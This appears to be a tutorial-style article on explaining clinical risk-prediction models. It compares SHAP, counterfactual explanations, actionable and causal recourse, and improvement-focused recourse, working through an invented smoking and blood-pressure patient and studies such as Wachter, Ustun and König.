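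A strict target also discards information. Blood pressure scores 0 for a target of 15% because changing it lowers the prediction only to 16%. Ignoring that drop of 9 percentage points makes sense for a lender with a fixed cut-off, but a patient would probably want to know about it. The score also counts easy and hard changes equally, so it depends on the range of values that the analyst allows. A score of 0 is more dependable than a high one because if no value in a wide range reaches the target, no value in a narrower range within it can.

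A high score does not show which way to change a feature or by how much. In a further test with continuous features, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit who would be approved after reducing this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. Given a list that named only "income", this person would have tried to raise it. An explanation has to state the new values to give a direction and an amount, as counterfactual explanations do.

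Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, extended the score to combinations of changes and to uncertain knock-on effects by sampling possible changes at random. If 29 sampled changes all fail to alter the prediction, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten possible changes would succeed. They applied the method to a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again. Of those predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% would have got the same prediction even with a cleared criminal record, mainly because of their age at release and a record of drug abuse. Before showing patients a list of factors, hospitals could run the same check on a clinical model to find those whose high predicted risk no change would lower.

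### Counterfactual SHAP

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, tried to fix SHAP by changing its baseline. Their version, Counterfactual SHAP, compares a rejected person with similar people whom the model accepted, usually the 100 nearest in the training data. It also adds an arrow to each feature, pointing up if those people's average value is higher than the rejected person's and down if it is lower.

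The new baseline can bring SHAP values much closer to the effects of real changes. Suppose the target for the invented patient is again 15% or less, and the baseline is a patient over 65 with high blood pressure who does not smoke. The two patients differ only in smoking, so by completeness smoking gets the full 10 points, which equals the drop in the prediction from changing that entry.

But a person under 65 who smokes and has high blood pressure also has a 15% risk and differs from the patient in one feature. If the baseline consists of these two people, age and smoking get 5 points each, and the arrow for age points down. The method as published does not prevent this, because it selects similar people regardless of which features can change. A clinical version would have to restrict the baseline to people of the same age, sex and medical history.

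Albini and colleagues tested the method on two lending datasets and one on wine quality, using up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They simulated users who changed one or more of the features with the highest attributions, following the direction of the arrows, and measured how much change was needed before the model accepted them. On all three datasets, users following Counterfactual SHAP needed smaller changes more often than users following SHAP with standard baselines. The result depends on people following the chart in this way, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to predict how users will respond. They compared their method only with other versions of SHAP, so the test does not show that it works better than trying the changes directly.

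The repair improves the choice of comparison and adds a direction, so it is a better default than comparing with the whole training population when the aim is to lower a prediction. It still averages over feature orders and does not show how large a change is needed. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) goes further with interactions. It starts from a change that someone has already chosen and divides the resulting improvement among the features, taking into account how the prediction moves along the way. For the invented patient, it would divide the 13-point improvement from changing both smoking and blood pressure, but someone would first have to run the model to find that improvement.

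## Do counterfactual explanations tell the patient what to change?

Counterfactual explanations come closer to telling a patient what to change than attributions do. They give input values that would have led to a different prediction, which a SHAP or LIME chart lacks. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant gets a figure to aim for without needing to understand the model.

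### Searching for the smallest change

The method takes the patient's record $x$ and searches for a similar record $x'$ whose prediction matches a target $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term is the penalty for missing the target, and $d$ is the distance between the two records. When $\lambda$ is small, the best solution changes almost nothing and misses the target, so the computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of $\lambda$ until the prediction is close enough.

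Someone also has to decide how to measure distance, since a unit of blood pressure and a unit of cholesterol are not comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values of feature $k$ and the median. If it is 10 for systolic blood pressure and 0.7 for cholesterol, lowering the pressure by 20 adds 2 to the distance, and lowering cholesterol by 0.7 adds 1. This formula favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain. Squared differences tend to spread small changes over all of them.

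The formula fails for yes-or-no features. If more than half of the population has the same value, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Developers need another way to weight a change such as stopping smoking.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a diabetes model with eight inputs, trained on data from women of Pima heritage. They asked what would bring each woman's risk score to 0.5. For one woman, the answer was an insulin level of 154.3 two hours into a glucose test, which would give a score of 0.51. For another, it was a glucose concentration of 158.3 together with an insulin level of 160.5. A patient cannot set her insulin level directly. She would have to do something that changes it, and the explanation does not include that action.

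The same search works for models that predict the time until an event such as death. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* describes a version that looks for changes that would raise the predicted average time by at least a set amount. In its example, the result is a drug dose of three tablets instead of one, which a doctor can change.

### Restricting the search to possible changes

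Suppose the target for the invented patient is a risk of 15% or less. Being a non-smoker or being under 65 would each be enough to reach it, and an unrestricted search could return either, although the patient cannot become younger. Published medical examples also include changes that patients cannot choose to make. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* lists an older age among the changes that would move one patient from low to high predicted risk. Emekçi (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk of readmission would be lower with fewer previous hospital stays.

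Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search into a problem with explicit limits. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that they can act on. The computer looks for the cheapest permitted action $a$ that reaches the target:

$$\min_{a}\;\text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{target},\quad a\in A(x)$$

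$A(x)$ is the set of changes open to this person, the same set that responsiveness scores use. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual restrictions, with examples mostly from finance. Here are medical equivalents.

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| The feature cannot change | Family history of heart disease |
| The feature can change in one direction only | The number of past heart attacks can only rise |
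| Only some values are possible | Cigarettes per day must be a whole number |
| Two entries must agree | A non-smoker must have 0 cigarettes per day |
| One change brings another | Five more years since quitting means being five years older |

For linear models, Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming, a technique that finds the best combination of discrete choices. In their experiments, it found the easiest action, or proved that none exists, in less than a tenth of a second per person. An ordinary search that finds no action doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed one.

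### The answer depends on the target and the costs

With age fixed, the invented patient can stop smoking (15%), treat their blood pressure (16%) or do both (12%). Suppose treating blood pressure takes 1 unit of effort. The table shows which solution takes the least effort as the effort of stopping smoking varies.

| Cost of stopping smoking | Target 15% or less | Target 16% or less |
|---|---|---|
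| 0.5 | Stop smoking | Stop smoking |
| 2 | Stop smoking | Treat blood pressure |
| Impossible for this patient | No solution | Treat blood pressure |

With a target risk of 15%, the recommendation is to stop smoking, however hard that is, unless the patient cannot do it at all. With a target of 16%, the recommendation depends on the difficulty assigned to each change. The choice of target therefore needs as much justification as the difficulty values, and a difference of one percentage point in predicted risk is hardly a reason to choose the harder change.

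Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of a change in percentiles of the population. One of their measures is the largest percentile shift among the changed features, so a score of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. This puts all features on one scale, but how common a value is can differ greatly from how hard it is to reach. If 85% of people do not smoke and 60% have normal blood pressure, stopping smoking is a shift of 15 percentiles and reaching normal blood pressure is a shift of 40. Stopping smoking then looks much easier than taking blood pressure tablets, only because most people do not smoke. The method also lets experts set the difficulty of changing each feature, which they would need to do for clinical use.

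Decisions during model development also affect the cost of recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained credit models on data from 30,000 people, varying the penalty on model complexity. The penalty had little effect on accuracy, but the strongest one raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan, and proposed replacing it with one for recent defaults. A clinical model that records "ever smoked" has the same problem, because a smoker cannot lower its prediction by quitting. A feature for current smoking, or years since quitting, would let the prediction change when a smoker quits.

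### Many answers and no agreed way to choose

When features are continuous, endless combinations of values can reach the target. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different answers, because the closest one may involve something the person cannot change. Ustun and colleagues produce such a list by finding the easiest action for each combination of features. One applicant in their credit data could either pay $790, or pay $515 and have a zero balance in one more month.

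DiCE, short for diverse counterfactual explanations, is a widely used program that searches for a whole set of answers at once. It adds a reward for variety to the objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y'\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_n)$$

Each $c_i$ is one changed record. A larger $\lambda_2$ gives answers that differ more from each other but usually require larger changes. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* describes using DiCE to find which blood markers would have to change for a model to move a patient from cirrhosis to a healthier category. The researchers limited each marker to a permitted range and note that clinical validation with such ranges is still an open problem.

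Different recourse methods also give different answers. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) collected 27 of them in *Recourse Bench* and noted that their aims can conflict. Some minimise the size of the change, some minimise the number of features changed, and others favour answers that are realistic or that still work after the model changes. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for choosing among measures of quality, beyond checking that the suggested change really alters the prediction.

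It describes shortening the list by dropping any option that another one matches or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one. The remaining options are called the Pareto front. If stopping smoking takes 2 units of effort and treating blood pressure takes 1, all three of the invented patient's options remain, because each one with a lower predicted risk also takes more effort. If stopping smoking takes 0.5, treating blood pressure alone drops out, since it takes more effort than stopping smoking and leaves a higher risk. The patient would still have to choose between stopping smoking and doing both. That choice depends on what the patient values, so no technical measure can settle it.

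### Costs and limits that differ between patients

A patient with severe arthritis may be unable to exercise more, even though physical activity counts as changeable for the population as a whole. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, tested what happens when people can change only some of the features that are changeable in principle. They used simulated loan applicants with four such features and randomly chose which ones each applicant could change.

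They compared two methods. One searched a grid of possible actions for each applicant and accepted only plausible results, where the new profile was at least as common in the data as the old one. The other used a trained neural network, which was much faster and favored plausible results but did not require them.

| Features the person could change | Grid search: reaches the target (%) | Neural network: reaches the target (%) | Neural network: plausible profile (%) |
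|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 88.6 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| 2 | 53.9 | 99.1 | 48.1 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 83.6 | 25.8 |

The grid search found an answer for almost everyone when four features could change, but for only about one in five people when one could. The plausibility requirement explains part of this drop, though Budde and colleagues saw a similar trend without it. The neural network appears to do better if we count only whether the prediction changed, but with one changeable feature, three quarters of its answers were profiles less common than the person's own.

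Budde and colleagues propose asking people in advance which features they cannot change and how hard the others would be to change. When the simulated applicants ranked all four features by difficulty, the share of them told to change their least preferred feature fell from 85% to 3% with the neural network, and from 61% to 44% with the grid search. But the share of the neural network's profiles that were plausible also fell, from 89% to 53%.

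The percentages depend on the loan data and the simulated preferences, so they are not estimates of how many patients would have no option. But the direction of the effect would be the same in any clinic, because removing options can never make a target easier to reach. The questions would also be easy to ask in a consultation. A program that treats an impossible change as merely difficult may still recommend it.

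### When no permitted change is enough

Lawless and colleagues call a prediction fixed when no action in $A(x)$ reaches the target. They mention a model for allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom that excluded young patients, however ill they were. The prediction helped determine treatment, and patients could not change their age.

Checking the patients in a dataset can miss such groups if few or none of their members are in it. Lawless and colleagues instead search the whole range of possible patients for the largest "box", a set of lower and upper limits on the features within which every person has a fixed prediction. Their method works on linear models and needs only the model, the permitted actions and a description of the population. Since many medical risk scores are public while patient records are not, outside researchers could use it to check a score before a hospital adopts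 it. The published tests cover consumer finance, content moderation and criminal justice.

In the invented model, "over 65" is such a box for any target below 12%. The formula alone proves it, without any patient data.

A patient who cannot lower their predicted risk to 10% may still benefit from lowering it from 25% to 12%, and even a risk that no change would lower can be a good reason for closer monitoring. A clinical program should therefore report the lowest prediction the patient can reach rather than "no solution", which could discourage a patient who has a lot to gain.

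### Advice that fails when the model is retrained

Stopping smoking brings the invented patient exactly to the 15% target. If the hospital retrains the model and every prediction rises by one point, that patient gets 16% and misses the target. Making both changes would have given 13%.

In a bachelor's thesis, Emekçi measured how often this happens with medical data. Emekçi trained five models on records of patients with diabetes from 130 US hospitals, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Emekçi then generated counterfactuals with DiCE and compared them across the models.

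| Measure | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Changes that work for one model also work for another | 0.65 |
| The models agree on which features to change | 0.51 |
| They agree on the direction of change | 0.81 |
| They agree on the size of the change | 0.85 |

About a third of the advice failed on another model that was equivalent for practical purposes. The advice from the two models differed mostly in which features to change. When it involved the same feature, it usually changed that feature in the same way. The test covered only one dataset and one type of model, but it was also lenient, because hospitals normally retrain on new patients, which would probably change the advice more than a new random seed does.

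*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) concludes that existing counterfactual methods for repeated measurements have limited reliability in clinical settings, because minor variations in a patient's measurements are inevitable. For example, a blood pressure reading can differ by several units from one visit to the next.

One remedy is robust advice, which recommends only changes that would work for most of the models that might replace the current one. But in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) simulated model updates in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets and report that robust advice pushes people towards profiles typical of the majority, leaves them fewer options and widens existing disparities between groups. The invented patient would also face a greater burden, because the robust advice is to make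 both changes instead of one.

Ganesh and colleagues would shift part of this burden to developers. When developers update a model, they can usually choose among several that fit the data about equally well, so they could pick one that keeps earlier advice valid. In a hospital, this would spare patients who followed the advice from seeing their predicted risk stay above the target. But a lender can keep its promise by approving the loan, whereas a hospital's choice of model changes only the patient's predicted risk, not their actual risk.

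### Turning counterfactuals into attributions, and back

Attributions and counterfactuals are related, because an attribution can be computed from a set of counterfactuals. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals in which it changes, so a feature that changes in three out of four scores 0.75.

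For the invented patient and a target risk of 15% or less, six of the eight rows in the model's table are counterfactuals. A feature's score is the share of these six in which it differs from the patient's value. Age and smoking each differ in four, so both score 0.67, and blood pressure differs in three, so it scores 0.5. SHAP, by contrast, ranks age clearly above smoking. If age cannot change, the only remaining counterfactuals are stopping smoking alone and stopping smoking while also lowering blood pressure. Smoking then scores 1, blood pressure 0.5 and age 0, which is a more useful ranking for the patient.

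Counterfactuals can also test an attribution. Mothilal and colleagues take a highly ranked feature and call its value necessary if changing only that feature can alter the model's decision. They call the value sufficient if the decision never changes when they hold that feature fixed and change all the others. In their account, counterfactual methods search for necessary values, while LIME and SHAP tend to favour sufficient ones, so the two approaches can rank features differently even when both work as intended.

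They illustrate the difference with a model that predicts yes when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge 0.5$, for a person with both features at 1. LIME and SHAP give $x_1$ much more importance because its weight is larger. But the person's total is 0.55, just above the cut-off, so lowering either $x_1$ to 0.88 or $x_2$ to 0.49 changes the decision. If the person can change only $x_2$, LIME and SHAP give more importance to the feature that the person can't change.

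On three datasets about income and credit, Mothilal and colleagues found that the top features from LIME and SHAP were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's decision. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing any one of the top three altered the decision less than half the time, while changing the features outside the top three almost always did. The comparison favours the second group because it has 17 features, but it still shows that a reader who looks only at the top three would overlook most of the ways to change the decision.

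The tests were repeated on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features: 13 from triage, 9 demographic and 200 for the patient's complaints. Across 200 test patients, the importance scores from LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. Changing only the feature that LIME ranked third produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. This was mainly because LIME ranked the triage nurse's severity rating third in about a quarter of cases.

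The severity rating also shows the limits of ranking features by counterfactuals. Changing the rating often changes the prediction, but recording a lower rating would not make the patient less ill.

### From a target value to a treatment plan

A counterfactual such as "systolic pressure of 125 instead of 150" gives a clinician and a patient a specific goal to discuss, which an attribution such as "+6 for blood pressure" does not. The patient could pursue that goal with tablets, weight loss or less salt. The counterfactual does not distinguish between these options, although each may also affect other features in the model.

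A counterfactual explanation also compares two records as if no time passed between them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* argues against searching for the smallest change to the input when treatment unfolds over time, and says explanations should describe sustained actions that make clinical sense. For the invented patient, "non-smoker with normal blood pressure" does not specify which change to attempt first or how long either would take.

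Nor does the 15% for "non-smoker" show that stopping would improve the patient's health, since the search looks only at the model.

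## If the prediction falls, does the patient's health improve?

The patient's health improves only if the change acts on a cause of the disease. A smoker who falsely tells the clinician they have quit gets the same drop in predicted risk, from 25% to 15%, as one who has quit. Even a real change can have no effect on the disease, because a prediction model may rely on features that accompany a disease without causing it.

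Readers can easily mistake an explanation chart for evidence about causes. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from CHAI, a UK research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a hypothetical model that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with low blood pressure contributing most to the prediction. The chart shows only that the model used the blood pressure entry. A clinician will be tempted to conclude that sepsis has made the pressure drop, which may be true but doesn't follow from the chart. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists reading SHAP values as facts about real-world causes among the common misinterpretations.

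### Why an accurate model can mislead about action

A prediction model estimates how common a disease is among people who are observed to have certain values. A patient deciding what to do needs to know how common it would be if somebody set a value. Statisticians call this an intervention and write it with the word "do":

$$P(Y\mid X=x)\ \text{(observed)}\qquad\qquad P(Y\mid do(X=x))\ \text{(set)}$$

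Suppose 20% of people have diabetes, and kidney disease affects 40% of people with diabetes and 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that 80% of people with diabetes take insulin, nobody else does, and insulin has no effect on the kidneys.

| | Kidney disease among people observed in this group (%) | Kidney disease if everyone were in this group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes insulin | 40 | 16 |
| Does not take insulin | 11 | 16 |

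A model with insulin as its only feature predicts a 40% risk of kidney disease for a patient who takes it, and 11% if we change the entry to "no insulin". Both predictions are accurate for the groups they describe. But stopping insulin would not prevent kidney disease and could seriously harm the patient. Diabetes is a confounder, meaning that it causes both insulin use and kidney disease. A developer who wants accurate predictions has no reason to leave insulin out, since it is the model's only information about who has diabetes.

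### Three wrong conclusions from one good model

Carriero and colleagues built a simulation around this problem, so that they could compare a SHAP plot with causes they had chosen themselves. They started from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

- Smoking → high blood pressure → kidney disease
- Age → kidney disease, with further arrows from both to hospital admission
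- Diabetes → kidney disease, and diabetes → insulin prescription

They used the graph to simulate 20,000 hospital patients and trained an XGBoost model, a common type of boosted trees, to diagnose kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription. Diabetes was not an input to the model. On another 100,000 simulated patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.80, so it ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 80% of the time. It was also well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred.

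They then calculated SHAP values with a random sample of 5,000 patients as the baseline and drew a beeswarm plot. This plot has a row for each feature, with a dot for each patient. The dot's position gives the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value for that feature is high or low.

| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | None | Strongest association, raises the prediction |
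| Smoking | Raises the risk, through high blood pressure | Least important feature |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients get lower predictions |

Insulin looks harmful for the reason given above. Carriero and colleagues expect it would not have been an important feature if the model had included diabetes.

Smoking looks unimportant because it affects the kidneys through high blood pressure, which the model already includes. Suppose half of a population smokes, and high blood pressure affects 60% of the smokers and 20% of the non-smokers. Kidney disease affects 30% of people with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest, whether or not they smoke. Once a model has the blood pressure entry, smoking adds no information, so changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" doesn't change the prediction. But 22% of smokers have kidney disease, compared with 14% of non-smokers, and if the groups are otherwise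 alike, smoking accounts for the whole difference. High blood pressure is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. Changing only the smoking entry holds blood pressure fixed, so the comparison leaves out the way not smoking protects the kidneys.

Age looks protective because the data contain only hospital patients. Suppose kidney disease affects 10% of younger people and 20% of older people. Among younger people, 50% of those with kidney disease and 5% of those without it are in hospital. Among older people, the figures are 60% and 40%, because older people go to hospital for many other reasons.

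| | Kidney disease in the population (%) | In hospital, per 1,000 people | Of these, with kidney disease | Kidney disease in hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10 | 95 | 50 | 53 |
| Older | 20 | 440 | 120 | 27 |

Older people have twice the disease risk of younger people in the general population, but half their risk among hospital patients. Statisticians call admission a collider because arrows from two causes meet there in a causal diagram. Studying only people with the same value of a collider, such as only admitted patients, can create an association between its causes or reverse an existing one. The reversed association helps predict disease in similar hospitals but probably would not hold elsewhere.

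Collider bias can also arise from the features themselves. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reports that assessing one feature in the context of the others can turn a positive attribution negative, both in two-feature problems and in real data.

Carriero and colleagues designed their graph to produce these failures, so the simulation does not show how often real models have them. It does show that a model with good accuracy and calibration can still have them. Adding features is not a reliable remedy. Recording diabetes would have corrected the impression about insulin, but recording blood pressure hid the effect of smoking. Changing entries directly instead of reading SHAP values does not help either, because a search for the easiest way to lower a patient's prediction in this model could well return "stop insulin".

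### Transparent models have the same problem

Replacing the boosted trees with a regression that has one coefficient per feature would show exactly how the model works, but it would not make the coefficients causal effects. Reading them all as effects is a mistake that epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in many medical papers that lists every variable's adjusted coefficient. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) cites a study of violence at work and psychiatric drug use. The study's table listed gender, age, education and income alongside violence, as if all the figures had the same meaning.

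Their worked example is a study of how HIV infection affects the ten-year risk of stroke:

$$\text{log-odds of stroke}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{HIV}+\beta_2\,\text{smoking}+\beta_3\,\text{age}$$

If age affects smoking, both affect the chance of getting HIV, and all three affect stroke, then $\beta_1$ is the total effect of HIV. But $\beta_2$ is only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV, and $\beta_3$ is only the part of ageing's effect that passes through neither smoking nor HIV. Comparing $\beta_1$ with $\beta_2$ therefore means comparing a total effect with a partial one.

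If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still right, because the model adjusts for smoking, which is the factor's only link to HIV. But the smoking coefficient mixes the effect of smoking with that of the unmeasured factor. The age coefficient is also wrong, because age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking. This makes smoking a collider, so holding it fixed creates an association between age and the unmeasured factor.

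The hidden factor can also distort interactions. The effect of HIV may really differ between smokers and non-smokers, but if the hidden factor causes the difference, quitting would not change the effect. The same doubt applies to the 6 points the invented model adds for smokers with high blood pressure.

Better data would not make every coefficient a total effect, because each feature needs its own adjustments. To estimate the total effect of smoking, an analyst must adjust for its confounders but not its mediators. But as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out, a single model applies the same adjustments to all its features. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that each exposure generally requires its own model, and Westreich and Greenland also recommend using separate models to estimate different effects. SHAP values for a linear model are multiples of its coefficients,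 so they can't all be read as total effects either.

### A better prediction without a better outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a better prediction "acceptance" and a better real outcome "improvement". In their simplified example, a hospital uses a model to decide which visitors may enter without a Covid test. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. In 95% of cases, people have symptoms if they are infected and no symptoms if they are not.

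A logistic regression trained on 2,000 simulated visitors admits everybody without symptoms and rejects everybody with them, whether or not they are vaccinated. Getting vaccinated takes 0.5 units of effort, while suppressing symptoms with cough drops takes 0.1. The easiest way for a rejected visitor to get admitted is therefore to take cough drops, which changes the model's prediction but not whether the visitor is infected.

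For visitors who follow this advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 5%, because most of them are infected and the model now classifies them all as healthy. If the hospital retrains the model on data from before and after visitors followed the advice, the new version relies less on symptoms and rejects unvaccinated people even if they have none. Cough drops then help only the rejected visitors who were already vaccinated, who make up about 13% of those rejected by the example's probabilities.

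*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the same cycle in credit scoring. Applicants can open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. When they do, the scores become less accurate, the lender retrains the model, and the old advice stops working. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave applicants less incentive to game the score.

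Unlike a loan applicant, a patient usually gains nothing from a lower predicted risk alone, and may be harmed by it if the higher prediction would have led to treatment. Some patients are exceptions, such as those mentioned in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) who are refused surgery because of a high risk of complications, and who change their diet and habits before asking again. But even these patients need the real risk to fall, because they will undergo the operation.

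### Following a change through the other features

Non-causal recourse assumes that a person can change one entry in their record while the others stay the same. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) instead propose causal recourse, which treats each action as an intervention and calculates its effects on other features. The goal is still to find the easiest action that reaches the target prediction, but causal recourse uses the model's prediction for the person's record as it would be after the action and its effects. Calculating that record requires a structural causal model, which has an equation for how each feature depends on its causes, plus a term for everything else that affects that feature in that person.

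In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary:

$$\text{savings}=0.3\times\text{salary}+U$$

1. Work out the applicant's personal remainder from the current figures: $U$ = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
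2. Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings with the same remainder: 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, so a rise of $10,000 is enough instead of $25,000.

Knock-on effects can also make a target harder to reach. Plečko and colleagues describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. An extra 0.5 of income would be enough if the applicant's spending stayed the same. But if they spend half of any extra income, they need an extra 1, and if they spend all of it, no increase is enough.

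Suppose the invented patient's blood pressure would return to normal after they stopped smoking. Stopping would then change two entries, and the prediction would fall to 12% instead of 15%. A counterfactual search would list these as two separate changes and count the effort of both.

Karimi and colleagues proved that if none of the features listed in a counterfactual affects another feature, changing only those features is sure to produce the record the counterfactual describes. Clinical measurements rarely meet this condition. The method Karimi and colleagues propose requires the complete structural causal model and no hidden common causes.

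Causal recourse still aims to change the prediction. In the Covid example, it recommends cough drops because suppressing symptoms changes the prediction and has no effect on vaccination, the model's only other feature.

### Aiming at the outcome

König and colleagues add the real outcome to the causal model and require the action to improve it. They call the result improvement-focused causal recourse. Its central quantity is the improvement confidence, the probability that the outcome $Y$ is good (coded as 1) after action $a$. It has an individual version and a group version:

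$$\gamma^{ind}(a)=P\bigl(Y^{post}=1\mid do(a),\,x^{pre}\bigr)$$

$$\gamma^{sub}(a)=P\bigl(Y^{post}=1\mid do(a),\,x^{pre}_{G_a}\bigr)$$

The individual version uses the person's whole record before the action, $x^{pre}$, and needs the full structural causal model. The group version uses only $G_a$, the features that the action does not affect. It needs the causal graph, data and no hidden confounders, but not the model's equations. The program then searches for the least burdensome action with a confidence above a chosen level, such as 95%.

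Under the example's equations, an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has a 0.5% chance of being free of Covid, and cough drops do not change that. Vaccination gives a group confidence of 91%, the figure for vaccinated people in general, and an individual confidence of 99.5%. The individual figure is higher because the equations assume that vaccination has the opposite of its usual effect in 9% of people, and an unvaccinated person with symptoms is almost certainly not one of them. The example is schematic, since a vaccine does not cure an existing infection, but it shows how much the individual figure depends on the assumed equations.

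König and colleagues also tested the methods on a more detailed simulation with seven features, including vaccination, population density, fever and fatigue. They ran it ten times, with 200 people in each run. The table gives the results for a confidence level of 95%, a setting that does not apply to the plain counterfactual method.

| Method | People who improved (%) | People whom the original model accepted (%) | Average cost |
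|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Causal recourse, individual | 0 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Improvement-focused, individual | 95 | 95 | 1.97 |
| Improvement-focused, group | 90 | 90 | 1.73 |

The improvement-focused advice took about three times as much effort, but it was the only advice that reduced infection. In another simulation, where a model predicted applicants' programming skill, the advice from counterfactuals and causal recourse was to polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or more experience.

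These results depend on correct causal knowledge, so they don't show how well the method would perform in a clinic. They also suggest a simpler safeguard, which is to let ordinary causal recourse change only causes of the outcome. König and colleagues proved that, without hidden confounders, the group's chance of improving is then at least as high as the predicted score that the advice guarantees. In a simulation where every feature was a cause, causal recourse improved outcomes for only about half of the people because it aimed just past a cut-off of 50%. A clinical program would need a stricter target.

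Advice about causes does not replace an explanation of the model. König and colleagues describe someone whose predicted Covid risk is high because of a spurious association with their country of origin. That person cannot use this information to lower their risk, but needs it to contest the decision.

### Attributions that use a causal graph

Researchers have also tried to build causes into SHAP itself. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change how the method fills in absent features. Standard SHAP usually draws them from the baseline population without regard to the features already set. Causal Shapley values draw them from the distribution that would follow from setting those features:

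$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

In the population where smoking causes kidney disease only through high blood pressure, the average prediction is 18%, and the prediction for a smoker with high blood pressure is 30%.

| Method | Smoking | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SHAP | 0 | 12 |
| Causal Shapley values, averaged over both orders | 2 | 10 |
| Causal Shapley values, causes always first | 4 | 8 |

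Setting "smoker" first raises the expected prediction from 18% to 22%, because it raises the chance of high blood pressure. Smoking gets all 4 percentage points if the method always sets causes first, and 2 if it averages over both orders. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect and show that standard SHAP can detect only direct effects. Setting causes first makes sense when their order in time is clear, but the values can then change abruptly when a causal link is assumed, even one with zero strength.

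One test of causal Shapley values used records of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. The model predicted similar numbers of hires for a day in October and a day in December, both at about 13 °C. Standard SHAP explained both predictions almost entirely by the temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season. Their explanations for the two days differed because 13 °C is cool for October but mild for December.

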